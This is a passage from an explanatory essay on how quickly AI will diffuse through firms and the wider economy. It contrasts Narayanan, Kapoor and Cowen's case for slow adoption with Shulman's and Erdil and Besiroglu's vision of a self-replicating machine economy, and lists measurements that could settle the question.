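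Narayanan and Kapoor think the trend holds only where a machine can practise quickly and safely. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improve with practice, but they took two decades because safety limited how much developers could increase the distance driven from one round of testing to the next. Suppose a developer can safely drive ten times as far in each round as in the one before, and needs two years to learn from each round. Going from a thousand miles to a billion would then take six rounds, or 12 years, and faster computers would hardly shorten that time.

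Booking travel or answering customers is less dangerous than driving, but mistakes are still serious enough that few firms would let an AI agent learn by making thousands of them. Much of what the agent needs to know is unwritten, such as which client expects a phone call before a bill. Companies have reasons not to share private data with AI developers, so the learning has to happen industry by industry and sometimes company by company. Some knowledge, such as whether a drug works, comes only from experiments on people, and societies limit how fast anyone can run them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI products and their users will develop together over decades, even if research on AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast.

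Narayanan and Kapoor defended the argument in September 2025 in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year, yet fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. ChatGPT apparently took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, after the people who were curious about it had tried it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant availability probably speeds up diffusion slightly. They think the effect feels much larger because people once had years to consider a new technology while its price fell, and now they have to decide about each new AI feature the day it appears.

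The thinking models are also evidence that AI can spread quickly. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, chose automatically when to think at length, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Habit had kept a huge number of people from using them, and OpenAI removed that barrier by changing how the product worked. This is possible when users don't have to do anything differently, but a default setting can't change who signs off an insurance claim.

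Revenue growth is another reason to doubt that use is as shallow as these figures suggest. AI companies' sales have grown about as fast as any on record, and customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. But a few heavy users, such as programmers, may account for much of the spending.

The writer Scott Alexander was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design better AI systems. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the main obstacles lie outside the systems, so a better design can't remove them. In a footnote, however, they conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds.

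They have since moved a little towards their critics. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement, which the 2025 guide had said the field was nowhere close to. They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than AI's abilities do. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers by leading AI agents. This is compatible with AI's results in mathematics, where computers can check proofs, because no computer can judge whether a research question was worth asking.

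The 2026 essay also treats the obstacles as things to reform. If clinical trials hold back drugs that AI has discovered, Kapoor and his co-authors ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. A government that made such reforms would shorten the delay, so historical lags are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread in countries that try to reduce them.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that the advanced AI in Narayanan and Kapoor's account would think and generalise much as people do, so "normal" is a strange word for it. The objection also matters for how fast AI could spread. A new employee picks up an office's unwritten rules within months, without anyone building a product around them. AI that generalised as well as a person could do the same, so adapting it to each company would take no longer than training a new colleague.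 Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether developers can create such a system in the laboratory. If it has to learn from years of real work first, slow adoption would also delay the development of AI that could speed adoption up.

### Using AI to install AI

AI can help a firm reorganise around it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. It can write software to connect itself to the firm's records, turn meeting notes into procedures and teach the staff, and such work makes up much of the complementary investment that AI needs. The department in the earlier example would lose 5 a year by adopting AI because it would have to spend 20 on reorganising. If AI did half of that work at no extra cost, the department would gain 5 instead. Each improvement in the models would then make adoption cheaper as well as more useful.

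How much time this saves depends on how much of the work people must still do. If a reorganisation takes 12 months and AI reduces ten of them to almost nothing, the firm finishes in about two. If AI can shorten only six, the firm still needs the other six, however fast the model becomes. People probably spend those months deciding matters such as who loses a job and who is responsible for mistakes.

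AI laboratories are the best place to see how fast a willing adopter can move, because they have the newest models and staff who understand them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher's agents did 5.7 working days' worth of work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024.

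Even there, a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of AI a day, nearly ten times the median. Some of the gap must come from differences between jobs, but these researchers work for the company that makes the agents, so lack of access can't explain much of it.

The agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March, to 46 per cent, but results varied by type of task. OpenAI found that the agents succeeded unaided 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar also reports rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. Of these tasks, writing serving code is probably the closest to what an ordinary firm needs when it connects AI to its live systems.

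A low success rate costs more than it first appears to, because someone has to check all the work:

hours saved per task = success rate × hours the task takes a person − hours spent checking

For a three-hour task that takes half an hour to check, an agent that succeeds 79 per cent of the time saves about 1.9 hours on average, while one that succeeds 25 per cent of the time saves only 15 minutes. If checking takes an hour, the weaker agent wastes 15 minutes on average. Long checks are realistic, since TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take considerable time to correct.

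OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate. People have also supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one of them credited the company's coding assistant, Codex, with identifying key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), hard-to-automate tasks and a shortage of computing power could hold research back as agents do more of it.

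OpenAI went from light to heavy use of agents in months, which counts against any general rule that organisations take decades to do this. But its researchers mostly write software, the work that agents do best, and they have an unusual budget. At $2,400 a day, their use comes to $600,000 per person over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but an outside firm might, and few firms could justify spending that much on an ordinary office worker, even if AI is cheap to try.

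Agents also need someone to tell them what to do. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Narayanan and his colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released it. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. The equivalent of that prompt for an insurance company's claims department would be a full description of how the department works, which most departments have never written.

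AI companies now send engineers to help customers use their models. OpenAI's "forward deployed engineers" work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to fit AI into their work. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* reports that Anthropic has launched a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers in companies outside the technology industry. Neither company would need so many engineers on site if the models could already do all this integration. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark expects the technology to keep improving fast but to spread more slowly and messily than the AI industry assumes, according to Search Engine Journal's *MIT, Anthropic & OpenAI Sent The Same Warning*. His forecast is more credible because his company would profit from fast adoption, though the company also has a reason to reassure people about their jobs.

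### Companies that start with AI

If the people inside firms slow the adoption of AI, a company with hardly any people should avoid that delay. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman describes companies run entirely by AI systems. He expects them to be faster and cheaper than companies that rely on people for decisions, and eventually to drive those companies out of business. Cotton and flour mills provide partial support for this, since new mills adopted new sources of power much sooner than existing ones.

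Direct evidence on AI-run companies is thin. Younger American businesses are more likely to use AI, but the surveys don't measure how many companies are run by AI. The nearest examples are Waymo, Doctronic and Nolla, where software does the central job. Each started with no older way of working to replace, yet none has displaced the established providers. Nolla and Doctronic still depend on their regulators, and Waymo needs billions of dollars of new capital while driving a tiny share of American miles. However, all three are in tightly regulated industries, so a company offering AI bookkeeping or advertising would probably be easier to start.

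Even an AI-run company would have to win customers from established firms. Suppose an AI-run bookkeeping company charges half the usual price and its rivals' customers have three-year contracts. If half of the customers switch to the newcomer when their contracts end, the established firms lose a sixth of their remaining customers each year and half of their market in just under four years. If only a tenth switch, because the others don't trust an unfamiliar company with their accounts, losing half the market takes about 20 years. Trust matters far more in this example than the length of the contracts, and it is harder for a newcomer to buy than computing power.

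A company also needs people who can legally own it, sign for it and answer for its mistakes. In medicine or law, some of those people need licences. If one licensed person has to review every piece of work, the company can produce only as much as that person has time to review, and it loses much of its advantage over an ordinary firm.

Established firms can also respond by renting the same AI and by cutting prices, as long as the new price covers their running costs. The Mint article suggests that if Ode gives a few banks much better chatbots, other banks will have to follow. New companies could therefore speed up adoption without gaining a large share of the market. Anthropic's choice to sell to established companies through Ode, rather than compete with them, is a small piece of evidence on this point. Those companies' customers, licences and records may be worth more to Anthropic than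 starting from scratch.

Criminals can avoid most of these delays. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an attacker can do harm with a new AI capability without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Some harmful uses could therefore spread much faster than useful ones.

### Machines that build machines

In his larger argument, Shulman imagines AI that can do whatever the best professionals can, and robots that can do any physical job. The argument doesn't depend on existing firms, because these machines could mine materials, make chips and solar panels, and build more robots and factories themselves. The number of people would no longer limit growth, which would depend on how fast the machine economy could copy all its parts. Some living things copy themselves in days, so doubling every few months might even be a cautious estimate.

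An obvious objection is that computing power has become billions of times cheaper without accelerating growth. Shulman answers that computers could do only a small share of the economy's tasks, so each extra calculation was worth less than the last. In the past, doubling the amount of computing power raised the computer industry's revenue by about 15 per cent. Doubling a country's population, by contrast, can double its output once capital has caught up, because the new people can do every kind of work. As AI takes on more tasks, he expects the revenue gain from each doubling of computing power to rise towards a full doubling or more.

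Erdil and Besiroglu explain why this would change growth so much. In a standard model,

output = technology × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

If capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 26 per cent. If investment can also double the number of AI workers, output doubles. Some of those workers do research, so technology improves too, and output more than doubles. The larger output then funds a still larger expansion. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the AI workforce could grow very quickly and that automating many tasks within a few years would itself cause a burst of output. They consider growth at ten times today's rate plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but they don't think anyone should be highly confident of it.

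How fast such an economy could double depends mainly on how quickly its machines repay their cost:

doubling time in years ≈ 0.69 / (share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − yearly wear)

These illustrative figures show how productive the machines would have to be:

| Example | Share of output reinvested | Yearly output per dollar of machines | Yearly wear | Doubling time |
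|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly a rich country today | 25% | $0.33 | 5% | 21 years |
| A fairly productive machine economy | 50% | $0.50 | 10% | 4.6 years |
| Doubling twice a year | 80% | $2.00 | 20% | 6 months |

Today's economy can't sustain even the growth in the first row just by adding machines, because each new machine produces less if nobody is free to work with it. AI workers would remove that limit. But for the economy to double in six months, its machines, including power stations and chip factories, would have to produce twice their own cost every year. Power stations and chip factories now take many years to pay for themselves. The growth in the second row would still be the fastest any large economy has sustained.

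Rich countries often forbid the construction this would require. In New York and San Francisco, building restrictions have pushed housing prices to several times the cost of construction. Shulman answers that China and Dubai already build cities very quickly, and that more places will allow such building when it becomes much more profitable. If one country's economy doubled every year while an equally large neighbour's grew by 2 per cent, it would be more than 100 times the neighbour's size after seven years. A government might resist cheaper goods, but a rival with that much industrial and military power would be much harder to ignore.

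This pressure starts only once some country has succeeded, so it can't explain how the first country gets started. That country would need robots that can do almost any physical job, which nobody has built. It would also begin by buying chips, machinery and electricity from existing companies, no faster than they can supply them.

### Cowen's case for a slow take-off

Cowen (2025, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*) is as optimistic about the technology as the people who build it, but guesses that AI will add only half a percentage point a year to growth. After 30 years, incomes would be 16 per cent higher than they would otherwise be, a gain equal to about seven or eight years of ordinary growth. *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will raise American growth from 2 per cent a year to between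 10 and 15 per cent.

Cowen starts with the cost disease, the tendency of industries with slow productivity growth to take up a growing share of a country's spending as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose AI makes output grow by 20 per cent a year in industries with a fifth of all spending, while the rest of the economy grows by 1 per cent. Total growth is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1, or 4.8 per cent. If falling prices then cut those industries' share of spending to a tenth, total growth drops to 2.9 per cent, even though their output still grows by 20 per cent a year. Cowen expects governments, universities and other heavily subsidised institutions to be especially slow.

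Cowen also thinks that people will hold AI back more as it improves. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs will depend on how fast the regulator can approve them. The weakest member of a team often limits what it can achieve, and that member will soon be human, so much of the extra intelligence in a better model would be wasted. He adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, so more intelligence may not raise output by much.

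Much of this argument doesn't apply to Shulman's machine economy because it has no people at the points where Cowen expects delays. Even if AI only matched skilled people, a country could increase its output by making more copies of it, just as Japan produces far more than Singapore because it has many more people. The drug regulator in Cowen's example would remain, but a robot factory could make more solar panels without its approval.

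The two also differ over what people will want to buy. The Korea Times article lists childcare, elderly care, construction and hospitality among the industries where AI will have little effect. Shulman thinks even nannies will be robots, because a robot could be available day and night, teach better than the best human teacher and cost almost nothing. Parents who insisted on a human nanny would have to work roughly as many hours as the nanny did to afford one. His argument is weaker for people who want a human relationship and not just the result of the care, and nobody yet knows how many of them would pay for one.

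Like Jones, Cowen takes the steadiness of American growth, at about 2 per cent a year, as a guide. He can't fully explain it and advises against confident forecasts that depart from it. Shulman looks back to when some 10 million people owned little more than stone axes, and notes that total production has since grown far more than a thousandfold. Growth had already sped up before the American record begins, so the record is weaker evidence that growth can't speed up again.

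Cowen also argued in 2025 that market prices did not reflect an expectation of rapid transformation. The Korea Times article describes share prices as inflated and puts spending on the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion, so investors expect a lot from AI companies. But they can expect a few companies to earn huge profits without expecting the whole economy to grow several times as fast. Long-term interest rates are a better guide to expectations of economic growth, since people who expected to be far richer in ten years would have less reason to save, and lower saving would push rates up.

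### Energy, chips and construction

The Earth receives enough energy for a very large machine economy. Shulman estimates that people use about 10 trillion watts and that sunlight supplies thousands of times as much. Capturing 5 per cent of that sunlight would provide more than a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so computers as efficient as brains could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains for each person alive. The economy would eventually give off more heat than the Earth could release into space, but only after growing far beyond its present size.

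Today's chips are far less energy-efficient than the human brain, which uses about 20 watts. Shulman treats one of Nvidia's H100 AI chips as very roughly equal to a brain in computing power, but it draws about 700 watts, or perhaps 1,000 with cooling and other equipment. At 1,000 watts each, eight billion of them, one for each person, would use 8 trillion watts, about four fifths of all the energy people use today. At 20 watts each, they would use less than 2 per cent. Whether energy is a serious constraint over the next few decades therefore depends largely on how quickly chips become more efficient.

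Chip production is a tighter limit at first. At 10 million H100s a year, making eight billion would take 800 years, or about ten if production doubled every year. Sustained doubling would require new chip factories, mines and power lines, which human crews would have to build under ordinary planning rules until robots could do the work. The Korea Times article warns that electricity demand from data centres could meanwhile raise energy prices and interest rates, which would slow growth elsewhere. These limits make a slow start more likely, but they don't show that growth would stay slow once machines could do the building.

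AI companies could also decide to slow development. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. Models would then improve more slowly, and firms would have more time to catch up with them.

### What each side needs and what could settle it

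Narayanan, Kapoor and Cowen's case for slow diffusion depends on most of the economy having some slow steps that nobody can skip, such as getting a regulator's approval, getting an organisation's consent or having a person provide a service because customers want that. They could still be right if AI keeps improving. The faster change that Shulman, Erdil and Besiroglu predict requires AI and robots that can do nearly all work, including physical work, and at least one large country or region that lets them do it.

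AI could spread unusually fast through ordinary firms under much weaker assumptions. It would have to be reliable enough to work unsupervised and able to learn a firm's habits roughly as a new employee does. Such rapid adoption could happen without explosive growth, because the tasks AI can't do would still limit output.

Several measurements over the next few years could help to separate these views. The thresholds are rough:

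| What to watch | Would favour fast change | Would favour slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of American working hours that AI assists, about 6% in mid-2026 | 25% or more by 2029 | About 10% by 2029 |
| Hours of human work needed to install AI in an ordinary firm | Fall sharply with each new generation of models | Stay about the same |
| OpenAI's agents' success at writing code that serves models | Approaches their success at monitoring training runs | Stays far behind |
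| Share of sales going to new AI-run companies in bookkeeping or insurance | A fifth within five years | A few per cent |
| Growth in computer-industry revenue when computing power doubles | 50% or more | Still near 15% |
| Time for robot-run factories to double their capacity | Two years or less, with few extra staff | As long as for other factories |

Two of these results would be easy to misread. New companies could have a low market share even if AI had spread quickly, because established firms might have adopted it to keep up with them. Revenue could also rise for a few years because investors were paying for data centres before there was any demand, so the revenue to measure is what customers pay to use AI.

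Overall GDP growth would be a poor early test of Shulman's argument. Suppose a machine economy starts at 0.1 per cent of a country's output and doubles every year. It adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year. After five years it is only about 3 per cent of the size of the original economy, but after ten it is about as large. The early sign would be an industry that keeps doubling in size while employing few people and buying less and less from other companies.
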